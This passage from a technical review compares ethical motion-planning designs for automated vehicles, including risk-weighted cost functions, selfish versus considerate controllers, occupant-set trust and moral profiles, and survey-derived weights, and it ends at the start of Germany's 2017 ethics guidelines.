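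Hölzer also questions a statistic behind the book's claim that most people want to save the larger group. Kirchmair and Paulo cite a study by Bigman and Gray in which, they write, 81.6% of participants chose to save more lives when they could choose equal treatment instead. According to Hölzer, the study's supplementary data show that 81.6% chose equal treatment and 17.9% chose to save more lives. If Hölzer is right, the study is evidence against relying on public opinion to justify adding up risks, although its participants judged deaths that were certain rather than small probabilities of death.

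Hölzer concludes that a car facing a crash should brake by default. Swerving creates new dangers, because other drivers may react unpredictably and the car may lose grip or roll over if it leaves the road. The UN regulation on automated lane-keeping systems already allows swerving only if it is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and everyone else, does not cause a collision with another road user, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

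The Munich planner always considers braking but gives it no special status. Suppose that braking leaves a pedestrian with a risk of 0.10 and a driver in the next lane with none, while swerving gives each of them 0.08. With equal weights on total risk and equality, the cost function gives 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 for braking and 0.08 for swerving, so the car swerves. Swerving raises the combined risk from 0.10 to 0.16 in order to share it with a driver who would otherwise have faced none. With the survey weights, the car brakes, because the value is 0.0385 for braking and 0.0424 for swerving.

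This example favours Hölzer's default, at least when the car's estimates are poor. A planner that models only one kind of uncertainty shouldn't endanger a bystander because of a small difference in cost. When the difference is large and the next lane is clearly empty, the case for braking alone is much weaker. The UN rule allows for that, but the planner's bell curves never give a collision probability of exactly zero, so an engineer implementing the rule has to decide what probability is low enough to count as not causing a collision.

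### Towards a real car

The ethical part of the calculation takes almost no time, but calculating the predictions and risks it needs takes much longer. Geisslinger's prototype ran on one core of a laptop processor. In a scene with five other road users, it took 85 ms to predict their movements and another 22 ms to work out which areas they could legally reach. Together, these two steps exceeded the 100 ms available for each plan. Every trajectory then added about 2.7 ms, of which 1.6 ms was for risk and responsibility. A faster programming language and parallel processing should shorten these times considerably, since the planner can score each trajectory independently.

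When the journal version appeared in February 2023, TUM (2023) announced road tests of the software in EDGAR, the university's research vehicle, a converted Volkswagen van. The dissertation still lists these tests as future work. All About Industries reports that in June 2026 the TÜV Association, which represents German inspection companies, presented the results of a drive by EDGAR through Berlin traffic. The drive was a trial of a method for testing automated vehicles, so it doesn't show how the ethical planner would divide risk on a real street.

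Frenetix, an open-source planner from the same university, also samples trajectories and picks the one with the lowest cost. Its developers have run it in real vehicles on a test track and measured how far the car deviated from its plans. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses Frenetix to drive simulated cars and describes its cost function as user-defined, typically with a penalty for unacceptable risk. Users therefore still have to choose what the penalty measures and how much weight to give it.

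## Selfish and considerate versions of the same controller compared

Geisslinger's selfish planner served mainly as a baseline for the Munich design. Two later experiments focus on comparing selfish and considerate controllers. Each keeps the car, the traffic and most of the controller the same and changes whose risk counts. One uses an optimiser that computes a new plan every cycle. The other uses a neural network trained in advance, which makes the preference much harder to inspect or change afterwards.

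### Three costs for one planner

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, from researchers in Eindhoven and Ingolstadt, uses model predictive control. The cost function penalises leaving the reference path or speed, getting close to lane markings and road edges, and abrupt changes of speed or heading. To these penalties the designer adds one of three risk costs:

J_egoistic = (w / N) Σ γ(n) R_own(o, n)

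J_altruistic = (w / N) Σ γ(n) R_other(o, n)

J_collective = (J_egoistic + J_altruistic) / 2

The sums run over every other road user o and every step n of a 2-second plan. R_own is the risk of colliding with o from the car's side, and R_other is the risk of the same collision from o's side. N is the number of other road users, w weights risk against the other penalties, and γ is meant to make distant risks count for less. As published, γ grows with n, so its formula is probably missing a minus sign.

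The altruistic car gives no weight to its own occupants. The collective car weighs its own risk and everyone else's equally, without the Munich planner's extra terms for equality and greatest harm.

Risk here is expected severity, calculated with the method in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026). For every combination of position, heading and speed at which the two vehicles could be colliding, the method multiplies severity by probability, then adds up the results. Severity depends on kinetic energy and on which parts of the vehicles collide.

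To make this fast, the method covers each vehicle with a row of overlapping circles. *Risk in Stochastic and Robust Model Predictive Path-Following Control* (2023), which describes an earlier controller from the same group, used a single circle. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, a single circle must be 4.8 m across, which is wider than a lane. Three circles need to be only about 2.4 m across. They still stick out 0.3 m on either side, so two such cars passing 0.5 m apart count as touching. The method therefore tends to overestimate the chance of a collision, whereas the Munich planner tends to underestimate it.

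The vehicle model is a unicycle model, which is simpler than even the kinematic bicycle model. The controller sets the speed and the change of heading directly, and the model does not include a wheelbase or tyres.

### Estimating risk from the other side

To calculate R_other, the planner instead treats the other vehicle's predicted position as exact and the self-driving car's planned path as uncertain, because the other driver knows where their own car is but has to guess what the self-driving car will do. In the researchers' main example, the self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot. The self-driving car may detect exactly where the other driver is, while that driver is unaware of it.

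Suppose two cars, each 1.8 m wide, are expected to pass with their centres 2.5 m apart, and the self-driving car's estimate of the other's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. They touch if the distance between their centres falls below 1.8 m, which has a probability of about 1%. The next table varies only how well the other driver can predict the self-driving car. For simplicity, it uses the cars' true widths, sets every severity and weight to 1, and covers a single moment.

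| The other driver's uncertainty | Egoistic cost | Altruistic cost | Collective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.15 m) | 0.010 | almost 0 | 0.005 |
| Moderate (0.3 m) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| High (0.6 m) | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.066 |

The gap between the cars is the same in every row, but how dangerous the pass should look to the other driver changes. This perceived danger can matter physically, because a driver who doesn't expect the car may move into its path, but it doesn't measure injury. In the first row, a collective car that estimates others can predict it well gives the manoeuvre half the risk cost that a selfish car does, so it may drive more boldly than the selfish car.

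The car in the study does not estimate who can see it. The researchers note that models of how other people predict a self-driving car are "in their infancy", so they set the uncertainty in those predictions by hand to low, moderate or high, and used the same level for everyone in a scene. A real car would need to estimate where each driver is looking and what their mirrors cover.

The swap of roles is also incomplete. The kinetic-energy formula behaved very differently when calculated from the other vehicle's side, so the researchers kept each vehicle's average speed in its original place in the formula. The difference between the two sides therefore comes mostly from uncertainty about position and heading, and less from who would be hurt more.

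### Results for the three costs

The researchers used 683 CommonRoad scenes: 547 invented T-junctions, 71 invented merges and 65 recordings from the US 101 highway. They ran each scene seven times, once with the egoistic cost function and three times with each of the other two. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted.

At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped and let it pass. At one merge, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers' uncertainty was low. At the two higher levels of uncertainty, it slowed down and took a larger gap further back.

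Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and lowered every other road user's by 8.4 to 22.3%, depending on the uncertainty level. The altruistic planner had the highest combined risk cost of the three. It put much more risk on its own car but didn't consistently lower other road users' risk much further than the collective planner did.

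In the T-junction scenes, the altruistic car even came closer to other vehicles, with an average centre-to-centre distance to the nearest one of 3.6 to 4.0 m, compared with 4.1 m for the egoistic car. One likely reason is that the altruistic cost function treats the other vehicles' predicted positions as exact. A planner that ignores uncertainty about where people are will sometimes get too close to them, however much weight it gives to their interests, so a car has to take its own risk into account partly to protect other people.

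The researchers scored the planners with the same risk costs that the planners minimise, so it isn't surprising that the collective planner did well on collective risk. The size of the trade-off is more informative, but it mostly reflects T-junctions, which make up 80% of the scenes. The published formula for the overall averages, taken literally, would give T-junctions about 97% of the weight. The study also has no separate results for pedestrians or cyclists, whom most of the designs in earlier sections were meant to protect.

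The distance covered in each scene gives a rough measure of delay.

| Average distance travelled | Egoistic | Collective (low, moderate, high uncertainty) | Altruistic (low, moderate, high uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junctions | 52.3 m | 51.7, 51.8, 52.0 m | 51.2, 47.8, 46.4 m |
| Merges | 92.6 m | 94.2, 93.8, 91.6 m | 99.7, 94.1, 91.0 m |
| US 101 | 109.0 m | 108.2, 108.9, 109.5 m | 101.4, 107.8, 110.0 m |

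The collective car never travelled more than 1.2% less distance than the egoistic one, and at merges it travelled up to 1.7% farther. The altruistic car fell up to 11% behind at T-junctions.

### A limit on risk during training

*Learning to Drive Ethically*, from the Technical University of Dresden, puts the choice between selfish and considerate driving into reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error guided by a reward. The researchers call their driving agent EthicAR. Its neural network outputs three numbers: a target speed, a target sideways position, and the time in which to reach them, up to 2 seconds. A path planner joins the car's present state to that target with a smooth polynomial curve. A simple speed controller and a steering formula then follow the curve:

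δ = θ_p + arctan(k d / v)

Here δ is the steering angle, θ_p the heading error, d the sideways distance from the path, v the speed and k a tuning constant. With k = 1 per second, a sideways distance of 0.5 m adds 5.7 degrees of steering at 5 m/s but only 1.4 degrees at 20 m/s. This layer follows whatever path it receives and contains no ethical preference.

During training, the network earns reward for progress, for keeping to the desired speed and for reaching the destination. It loses reward for jerky plans, for leaving the road and for collisions. Risk enters separately, as a cost with a limit. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J(π) whose expected cumulative cost D(π) stays within a limit η:

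maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

The software handles the limit with a multiplier λ, which sets how much weight risk gets. It maximises J(π) − λ(D(π) − η), raising λ while D(π) is above the limit η and lowering it while D(π) is below.

Suppose the limit is 0.6, careful driving earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 0.4, and hurried driving earns 24 at a cost of 1.0. At λ = 5, hurried driving scores higher, 22 against 21. Its cost is over the limit, so λ rises, and above about 6.7 careful driving scores higher. But a policy that drives carefully two thirds of the time and hurriedly the rest has an average cost of 0.6 and a reward of 21.3, which is more than careful driving alone earns. The limit applies to the average, so it allows some dangerous journeys as long as enough others are safe, whereas the Munich planner's cap applies to every trajectory.

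In the ethical mode, the cost gives equal weight to the Munich planner's terms for total risk, equality and greatest harm, and omits its responsibility term. In the selfish mode, the cost is only the risk to the car itself. The Dresden researchers trained a separate network for each mode at each of three cost limits.

The selfish mode isn't entirely selfish, because both modes share a reward that penalizes collisions with other road users. The penalty is 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. These penalties are as clear an ethical preference as anything in the cost function.

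### Learning from rare dangers

Most moments of driving carry almost no risk. Reinforcement learning usually stores past moments and trains on a random sample of them, so the network would seldom practise on the dangerous ones. The researchers therefore used prioritised replay, which picks a moment more often if the network predicted its outcome badly. The priority of moment i is

pᵢ = ω_r |error in predicted reward| + ω_c |error in predicted cost|

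If 10 of 1,000 stored moments have a priority of 5 and the rest have 0.1, uniform random sampling picks one of those ten 1% of the time, while sampling in proportion to priority picks one 34% of the time. The weights shift towards whichever error is larger, but the weight on cost never falls below one sixth. A correction then scales down the effect of moments that are picked too often, so that the network doesn't overestimate how often danger occurs.

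The way the study calculates collision probability works against this effort. It sets the probability to zero unless the outlines of the two road users overlap on their most likely paths. In the earlier example, a cyclist was predicted to be 2.0 m to the side, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The Munich planner gave a 5.5% chance of a collision, but this method gives zero, so leaving more room does not lower the cost.

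When the outlines overlap, the probability is e^(−D²/2), where D is the distance between the centres in standard deviations. For a cyclist predicted to be 1.0 m away, this gives 14%, but the chance of actual contact on the same assumptions is about 66%. The study's risk figures are therefore better read as scores for comparing policies than as probabilities of injury.

### Results for the two modes

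Training and testing took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with scenes from Waymo's recordings in six American cities. The researchers tested the finished policies on 75 scenes that they had kept out of training. A policy trained on the reward alone produced an average risk of 0.082 for the car and 0.398 for others. EthicAR's figures were much lower in both modes:

| Cost limit | Own risk, selfish | Own risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical |
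|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 0.119 | 0.099 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.157 | 0.088 |
| 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.099 | 0.071 |

Other people faced 17 to 44% less risk in the ethical mode than in the selfish mode. At the two stricter limits, the vehicle's own occupants also faced about 30% less risk in the ethical mode.

In one test scene, the self-driving car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy traffic in the other lane. The reward-only policy overtook with a small gap, while EthicAR in ethical mode stayed behind. In another scene, a car turned right into the self-driving car's road without giving way. EthicAR slowed down although it had priority, while the reward-only policy crashed.

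The difference between the modes is less certain than it appears in the table. The spread between scenes was about as large as the averages. In the ethical mode, for example, others' risk at the strictest limit was 0.071 ± 0.074. The researchers also trained two reduced versions of the agent, one without prioritised replay and one without the network's memory of earlier moments. In five of six comparisons using these versions, the ethical mode put other people at more risk than the selfish mode did. The researchers blame ineffective training. If so, how well the network learns has a larger effect than whose risk counts.

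The same limit is also stricter in the ethical mode. Suppose the car has a risk of 0.02 and a single other road user has 0.10. The selfish cost is 10 × 0.02 / 2 = 0.10. The ethical cost is 3.33 × (0.06 + 0.08) = 0.47 before the greatest-harm term, which can only add to it. With the same limit of 0.6, an ethical agent therefore has to drive more cautiously than a selfish one, and some of its advantage may come from that.

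A revised version, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), reports in its abstract that the policy reduced conflicts by 25 to 45% over five training runs with different random seeds, while comfort stayed within 5%. Repeating the training is the right way to deal with noise, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the comparison is with the selfish mode.

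### What the occupants give up

The clearer result comes from the optimised planner. When it counted everyone's risk, its occupants' modelled risk rose by about 8% and their progress hardly changed. In Geisslinger's simulations, the car's occupants also suffered 6% more harm under the considerate planner than under the selfish one. If increases of this size carried over to real injuries, a car that seriously injured an occupant once in 10 million km with a selfish planner would do so about once in 9.3 million km with a considerate one.

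The Dresden researchers also conclude that considerate driving makes the occupants safer. Their figures support this at two of the three limits, and the ethical mode also gave a smoother ride. But a selfish policy that minimised its own occupants' risk could do at least as well by copying the considerate one. When the selfish policy comes out worse for its occupants, training either failed to find the best selfish way to drive or gave no incentive to find it. The second is likely, because once the cost is below the limit, training doesn't reward the network for reducing the risk further.

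Considerate driving can still help the occupants, since a car that leaves room for others is less likely to crash. Together, the two studies suggest that it adds at most a small risk for occupants, and that whether their risk rises or falls depends on how well the selfish version works. Delay is harder to judge for EthicAR because risk, acceleration and jerk don't measure how long a passenger spends behind a cyclist.

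The altruistic planner, which gave no weight to the occupants, increased both their risk and their travel time, with little additional benefit to anyone else.

### Reading and changing the preference

In the optimised planner, the preference is a setting. An engineer or inspector can see which of the three costs is active, calculate it for any scene, and switch to another before the next cycle. This let the researchers run the same planner through every scene seven times. Predicting what the car will do still takes a simulation, because the planner weighs the risk cost against the penalties for path, speed and comfort.

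In EthicAR, the cost formula exists only in the training software. The finished car uses a network, and none of its many numerical weights corresponds to a particular person's risk. The researchers write that designers could give pedestrians and cyclists more protection through "simple weight adjustments" in the cost function. But each adjustment requires training and testing a new network, and the reduced agents show that the new network may not follow the new cost weights.

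Training in advance does have the practical benefit of letting the software use information that no car has on the road, because the risk estimates are needed only while the network is learning. For pedestrians and cyclists, the researchers used the paths those people later took in the recording, with some random error added.

The preference is even harder to find when people's judgements replace the formula. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose between keeping straight, swerving left and swerving right when braking can't prevent a crash. They wrote 200 scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers, such as speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction. The numbers match features available in CARLA, a driving simulator, but they didn't train the network in CARLA and no simulated car drove the manoeuvres.

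The reward had three parts:

R_total = 0.3 R_base + 0.7 R_learned + λ R_explicit

R_base contains basic safety rules. R_explicit contains the moral theories: a utilitarian penalty proportional to the number of pedestrians hit, and a Kantian penalty of 100 for swerving into anyone. R_explicit is off by default (λ = 0). R_learned comes from a second network, trained on human raters' choices of the more ethical outcome in each pair. The network learned scores such that the probability of preferring A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(R_B − R_A)). If A scores 1 point higher than B, for instance, that probability is 73%.

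The "Kantian" version had to keep straight in all 200 scenarios, even if a neighbouring lane was empty, which is the same as Pickering and Burnham's stay-on-course rule. It learned to do so, but a program that ignored its input would have done equally well, so Mbrice and colleagues treat this version only as a check that the software works.

The utilitarian version was supposed to choose the direction with the fewest pedestrian casualties. It did so in 42.5% of the test scenarios with human feedback, while its accuracy reached 90.3% without it. The two figures probably don't measure quite the same thing, since 90.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 40 test scenarios and seems to be the high point of a training curve. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the network learned this preference faithfully.

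A failure of training explains the result at least as well. The network sometimes swerved right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A preference against swerving wouldn't by itself explain that difference. Self-sacrifice is also a strange explanation for the errors, because the correct answers counted only pedestrians, so a car that spared them at its occupants' expense should have scored well. One of the study's graphs compares the learned reward with the true one, and its caption attributes the gap to overfitting to "human preference noise".

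The experiment had only two raters, both from a college population, so it can't establish what people in general prefer. It also shows that the preference is difficult to recover afterwards. The researchers had to use the network's mistakes to infer which preference it had learned, and the mistakes were consistent with more than one.

### Unfamiliar situations

An optimised planner calculates the risk of each new scene as it arises, even if nobody has tested one like it. Every plan it accepts also stays within its limits on speed and turning. But the Eindhoven and Ingolstadt planner uses risk only to score paths, so no limit on risk stops the car from taking a dangerous path if the alternatives score worse.

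The calculation also depends on the accuracy of its predictions. The planner used the Munich group's prediction network, which often produced physically impossible movements and was overconfident about the first moments of a prediction. The researchers replaced its output with a constant-speed, constant-turn forecast whenever a predicted acceleration was too high. The Dresden study used the same network to predict vehicles, so similar errors could have affected what EthicAR learned.

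For a learned policy, the limit on average cost applies to the kinds of scene used in training, and some of the reduced agents didn't reliably meet it even there. EthicAR also takes in only the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists, and the study assumes its perception system is accurate. *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists typical failures of learned driving under changed conditions: drifting sideways near junctions, relying too heavily on the road layouts seen in training, and braking late in fog or when something blocks the view, which endangers pedestrians whichever mode the designers chose.

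Designers could combine the two methods. EthicAR's output is a short path, so separate software could calculate that path's risk to each road user before the car follows it, and brake if the risk exceeds a fixed cap. The cap would be a number that an inspector could read and a manufacturer could change without retraining. However, the check would have to run on the road, where it couldn't get the future paths of pedestrians and cyclists from a recording.

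## Who sets the weights: occupants, surveys and German law

A manufacturer that can read and change a car's risk cap still needs a basis for setting it. Researchers chose most of the values in the designs so far as examples, and the Munich group wants society to choose them. Two proposals are to ask the person in the car and to ask the public. German and EU law already rule out some answers that either might give.

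### A trust setting for the occupant

*Variable Trust Control Setting for Autonomous Vehicle Highway Navigation* (Pickering, Kim and colleagues, Aston University, 2025) describes a control setting that lets the occupant choose how much room the car leaves around other vehicles. The occupant picks one of five levels, from "no trust" to "complete trust", and can change it during the journey.

The simulation has two automated cars on a British two-lane highway that leads to a roundabout. One drives in the left lane at 60 mph. The other overtakes at 70 mph and must return to the left lane for its exit. The cars send each other their positions and speeds. Each car steers along waypoints using model predictive control with a dynamic bicycle model. The controller predicts 20 steps ahead and may turn the wheels by at most 30 degrees, at no more than 15 degrees per second. Separate rules set the speed.

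The trust setting adjusts the rule for changing lanes, which is outside the optimiser. Each car has three virtual boundaries in front and three behind. The outermost lies at the official British stopping distance, which is 96 m at 70 mph, plus 1.4 m for half the length of the simulated car. The middle boundary uses half the stopping distance and the innermost uses a quarter. The overtaking car may move back in once the two cars' middle boundaries no longer overlap. The trust setting multiplies the boundary distances by a factor ranging from 1.2 (no trust) to 0.8 (complete trust).

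If both cars were travelling at 70 mph, the lane change would need about 119 m between their centres with no trust, 99 m with medium trust and 79 m with complete trust. Human drivers are usually advised to leave a two-second gap, which is 63 m at that speed, so the occupant is choosing among fairly generous margins.

The study measures danger with a score

C = (1 − x/X)(1 − y/Y)

where x is the distance between the cars along the road, X the combined length of their outer boundaries, y the sideways distance and Y the combined width of their side boundaries, 4 m.

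| Setting | Multiplier | Peak score | Duration of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 1.2 | 0.13 | 7.05 s |
| Little trust | 1.1 | 0.18 | 8.15 s |
| Medium trust | 1.0 | 0.22 | 9.15 s |
| Medium to high trust | 0.9 | 0.27 | 10.15 s |
| Complete trust | 0.8 | 0.32 | 11.15 s |

Going from no trust to complete trust multiplies the peak score by about two and a half and lengthens the exposure by 58%. Much of this follows from the score's definition, because each step shortens the required gap by about 10 m, which is 5% of the two outer boundaries combined, and so raises the score by about 0.05. The score measures only the gap, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a crash is.

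In a second test, the researchers kept the boundaries at medium trust and varied the maximum steering rate from 0.10 to 0.30 radians per second (about 6 to 17 degrees). The peak score rose only from 0.22 to 0.23, and the duration stayed the same. Peak sideways acceleration, their measure of comfort, fell from 0.0062 to 0.0055, while the average rose slightly. These figures can't be in m/s², because a car accelerating sideways at 0.0056 m/s² would need almost a minute to change lanes, so at most they show the direction of the effect. Changing the boundaries had no effect on comfort.

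An earlier version, in D'Souza, Kim and Pickering's *Variable Trust Setting for Safe and Ethical Algorithms*, used fixed distances. Its inner "barrier" reached 10 m in front of and behind each car's centre, so a car could move in with only 20 m between centres, or about 0.6 seconds at 70 mph. Tying the boundaries to stopping distance probably matters more for safety than any setting the occupant can select.

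Pickering and colleagues say the added risk falls on the car's occupants, but the people in the overtaken car share it. The overtaken car also slows from 60 to 55 mph whenever another vehicle is inside its outer boundary, so one person's trust in their car delays someone else. The researchers expect users to accept smaller gaps as they grow more confident, which would reduce safety. They also hope the setting will make people trust the cars more, but the study had no human participants.

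### Moral profiles

A following distance is a mild thing to put on a dial. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose settings for the case in which every available manoeuvre hurts someone. Their Ethical Valence Theory starts from the idea that each road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and that the claim grows with the injury the person would suffer. Each road user also has a valence, a rank for how important society thinks it is to satisfy that person's claim. A moral profile then fixes how the car weighs its passengers against everyone else:

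- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the danger to the car's own passengers isn't severe.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the passengers, as long as the danger to someone with a higher valence isn't severe.

Danger counts as severe when the change in velocity during the impact exceeds 7.8 m/s for people in a frontal collision or 6.9 m/s for a pedestrian. These thresholds correspond roughly to a 10% chance of serious injury.

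In the worked example, the car can swerve left into another car, drive straight into a young pedestrian, or swerve right into a wall. Each manoeuvre has an 80% chance of going as planned. Otherwise, the car makes a neighbouring manoeuvre instead. The pedestrian has the highest valence and the passengers have the lowest.

| Starting speed | Pedestrian's change in velocity if hit | Passengers' change in velocity at the wall | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
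|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 14.1 m/s | 14.2 m/s | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 7.5 m/s | 5.6 m/s | 6.1 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, 15 m/s, the "altruistic" car runs over a child and the "egoistic" one drives its own passengers into a wall. Each profile contains an exception, and both apply because every collision at this speed is severe for somebody. In the most dangerous cases, an occupant who picked a profile by its name would get the opposite of what they expected.

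The thresholds also treat very different dangers alike. Once hitting the wall would give the passengers more than about a 10% chance of serious injury, the altruistic car's choice no longer depends on how badly it would hurt the pedestrian. The calculated harm barely distinguishes the two outcomes either, at 15.8 for the passengers hitting the wall and 15.7 for the pedestrian, even though seat belts and crumple zones protect the passengers at 14 m/s.

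Evans and colleagues don't insist that occupants choose the profile. In their account, designers install it and research into public attitudes informs the valences.

### What occupants would choose

In *Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles*, Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse (2020) want the occupant to choose among rankings of eight concerns, with the rankings based on ethical theories such as utilitarianism, altruism and egoism. The altruistic and egoistic rankings differ only at the top, where the altruistic one puts people outside the car first and the egoistic one puts passengers first.

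They also report the main objection, raised by Gogoll and Müller in 2017, that most people would choose the selfish setting and everyone would end up worse off. Suppose the considerate setting gives the occupant and a person outside a risk of 2 each, while the selfish setting gives the occupant 1 and the person outside 4. Whatever others choose, an owner is safer with the selfish setting. But someone who is equally often inside and outside such cars faces a total of 4 if everyone chooses the considerate setting and 5 if everyone chooses the selfish one. People who only ever walk or cycle face twice the risk under the selfish setting and never benefit from the lower risk inside the car.

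It is less certain that people would choose this way. Geisslinger reviews surveys in which people call a harm-minimising car the most moral but would rather own one that protects them. In other surveys, which gave probabilities of survival instead of certain deaths, people accepted danger to themselves more readily. In one experiment, *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants programmed the trade-off directly. For each of five levels of risk to the driver, they could set how high the risk to pedestrians had to be before the car would drive into a wall.

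The usual answer to the objection is a legal limit on the dial. Contissa and colleagues, whose 2017 proposal Millan-Blanquel and colleagues summarise, called theirs an "ethical knob". It runs from altruistic through impartial to egoistic, and in effect sets the weight w in

J = w × R_inside + R_outside

With w = 100, the car would choose certain injury to a pedestrian over a risk of just over 1% of the same injury to its passenger. Contissa and colleagues therefore want the law to limit how highly passengers may value their own lives. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues apply the egoistic ranking only when there are as many people outside the car as inside. This rule prevents the car from sacrificing two people to save one, but it doesn't limit how small a danger to the passenger can justify a large danger to a single pedestrian.

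### Estimating weights from choices

If the occupant shouldn't make the final decision, the weights could come from the people the car affects. Reed (2021) argues that government bodies should define "ethical goal functions", which may differ by region and change over time. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) calls such a function a mathematical description of what society expects of a vehicle. According to Connected Automated Driving's summary of that project, *How to deliver safe, ethical, equitable road use with automated vehicles*, regulators and developers would work out these expectations with the communities where the cars drive.

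Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, estimated an ethical goal function from data. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and kept 87 after attention checks. Each participant read 24 scenarios and, in each, chose one of two actions for the car, or neither. The actions differed on six attributes, each with four levels: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the legality of the car's action, environmental harm, and "fair innings", which is the victim's age.

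A multinomial logit model turns such choices into weights. It gives each action a utility, the sum of the weights β for its attribute levels, and converts the difference in utility between two actions into the probability of choosing one, by the same formula that Mbrice and colleagues used for their raters' choices. The software then searches for the weights that make the participants' actual choices most probable. Gros and colleagues fitted one set for scenarios with death or severe injury and another for milder ones. These are some of the differences for the severe scenarios:

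| Change in the outcome | Change in utility |
|---|---|
| The victim dies instead of being severely injured | −1.15 |
| The victim is not responsible, instead of fully responsible | −1.89 |
| The victim is a child, instead of over 80 | −1.30 |
| The car commits a minor traffic offence, instead of none | −1.71 |
| The car causes high environmental damage, instead of minimal | −0.60 |

A planner could use these weights by reversing their sign, so that a high utility becomes a low cost. Since a car knows only probabilities, each weight would count in proportion to the chance of that outcome on trajectory T:

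J(T) = −Σ β × P(outcome | T)

Suppose a car can either stay in its lane and kill someone, or briefly enter a bus lane and severely injure the same person. Entering a bus lane is the study's example of a minor offence. Staying in lane has a cost of 0.70. Entering the bus lane has a cost of 1.26, the sum of −0.45 for the injury and 1.71 for the offence. The car would choose the lower cost and kill the person, and the model predicts that 64% of participants would want it to.

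Every participant said that the car should always consider physical harm, but only 13% said the same of legality. The estimated weights, however, have problems. In the first version of the severe model, 13 pairs of weights had correlations above 0.8, so the data could hardly separate one effect from another. That version even penalised a minor offence more than a moderate one. Gros and colleagues removed or merged several weights before testing the model's predictions.

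Their full function has a first stage that should protect people from such results. If one action causes at most a minor injury and the other a severe injury or death, the car takes the less harmful action and ignores the other attributes. But death and severe injury are in the same group, so this ranking doesn't help in the bus-lane case. The ranking came from the pilot study, and the main experiment didn't test it because no scenario offered a choice between the two groups.

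The simplified model predicted 63.8% of choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors arise because participants disagreed with each other. If people split 65 to 35 in every scenario, no single function could predict more than 65% of their choices. Gros and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for full agreement. They got 0.29, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

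The study shows that researchers can extract a usable formula from people's choices, but it doesn't justify installing this one. Gros and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, young and from one campus, and they present the work as a proof of concept. They want to use simulations to show people what the formula would do, and revise it when people object. The bus-lane case would be a good one to show first.

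### The Munich survey

Geisslinger's survey, which was used to set the Munich planner's weights, asked a narrower question. Each of its nine items showed two people and two options, with a collision probability and a harm value from 0 to 1 for each person. Participants weren't in the scene and knew nothing about the people in it, so they couldn't favour themselves or the young.

One question shows how an answer becomes a weight. In option A, the first person has an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second person is safe. In option B, the first person has a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second person has a 20% chance of a harm of 1.0.

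| | Average risk | Difference in risk | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Option B | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

The average risk is the same, and the other two columns differ by 0.4 in opposite directions. Choosing A therefore means giving the greatest harm more weight than equality. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the software picks weights that best fit the answers.

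Of 273 participants, Geisslinger excluded 26 who answered a question in under two seconds. About 80% of the rest were men, and most participants were German and between 20 and 30. They found the survey through LinkedIn and a journal article about the planner. For 80.6% of them, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, whereas random answers would fit about 7% of the time. The three principles therefore describe the choices of most of these people well.

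Participants' weights on greatest harm ranged over about 85 percentage points, and participants split on a question that set greatest harm against total risk. Geisslinger used the average weights and calls the result a compromise, not a consensus. A later survey could ask whether people would accept a given setting rather than which one they prefer.

Using the weights on the road also depends on the planner's exponent γ, which the participants never saw. In the survey question, option A's greatest harm was 2.5 times its average risk. If the chance of a collision were 1% instead of 80%, the greatest harm would be 200 times the average risk, and an engineer has to decide how much γ should reduce that gap.

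The wording of a survey also affects its results. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* contrasts the Moral Machine with another survey. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment with millions of answers, people preferred to spare the young and the larger group. In the other survey, people wanted the car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this gave the best outcome. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* set its vehicles' courtesy from the answers of 182 people, who said both what a car will do and what it should do. The answers to the two questions were distributed differently, so the fleets based on them behaved differently.

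### Germany's ethics code and section 1e

In 2017 an expert commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 guidelines for automated driving. Geisslinger identifies four that are relevant to choosing a path. Designers should prevent dilemmas from arising. People come before animals and property. The car must not offset lives against one another or sacrifice bystanders. It must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age or gender.

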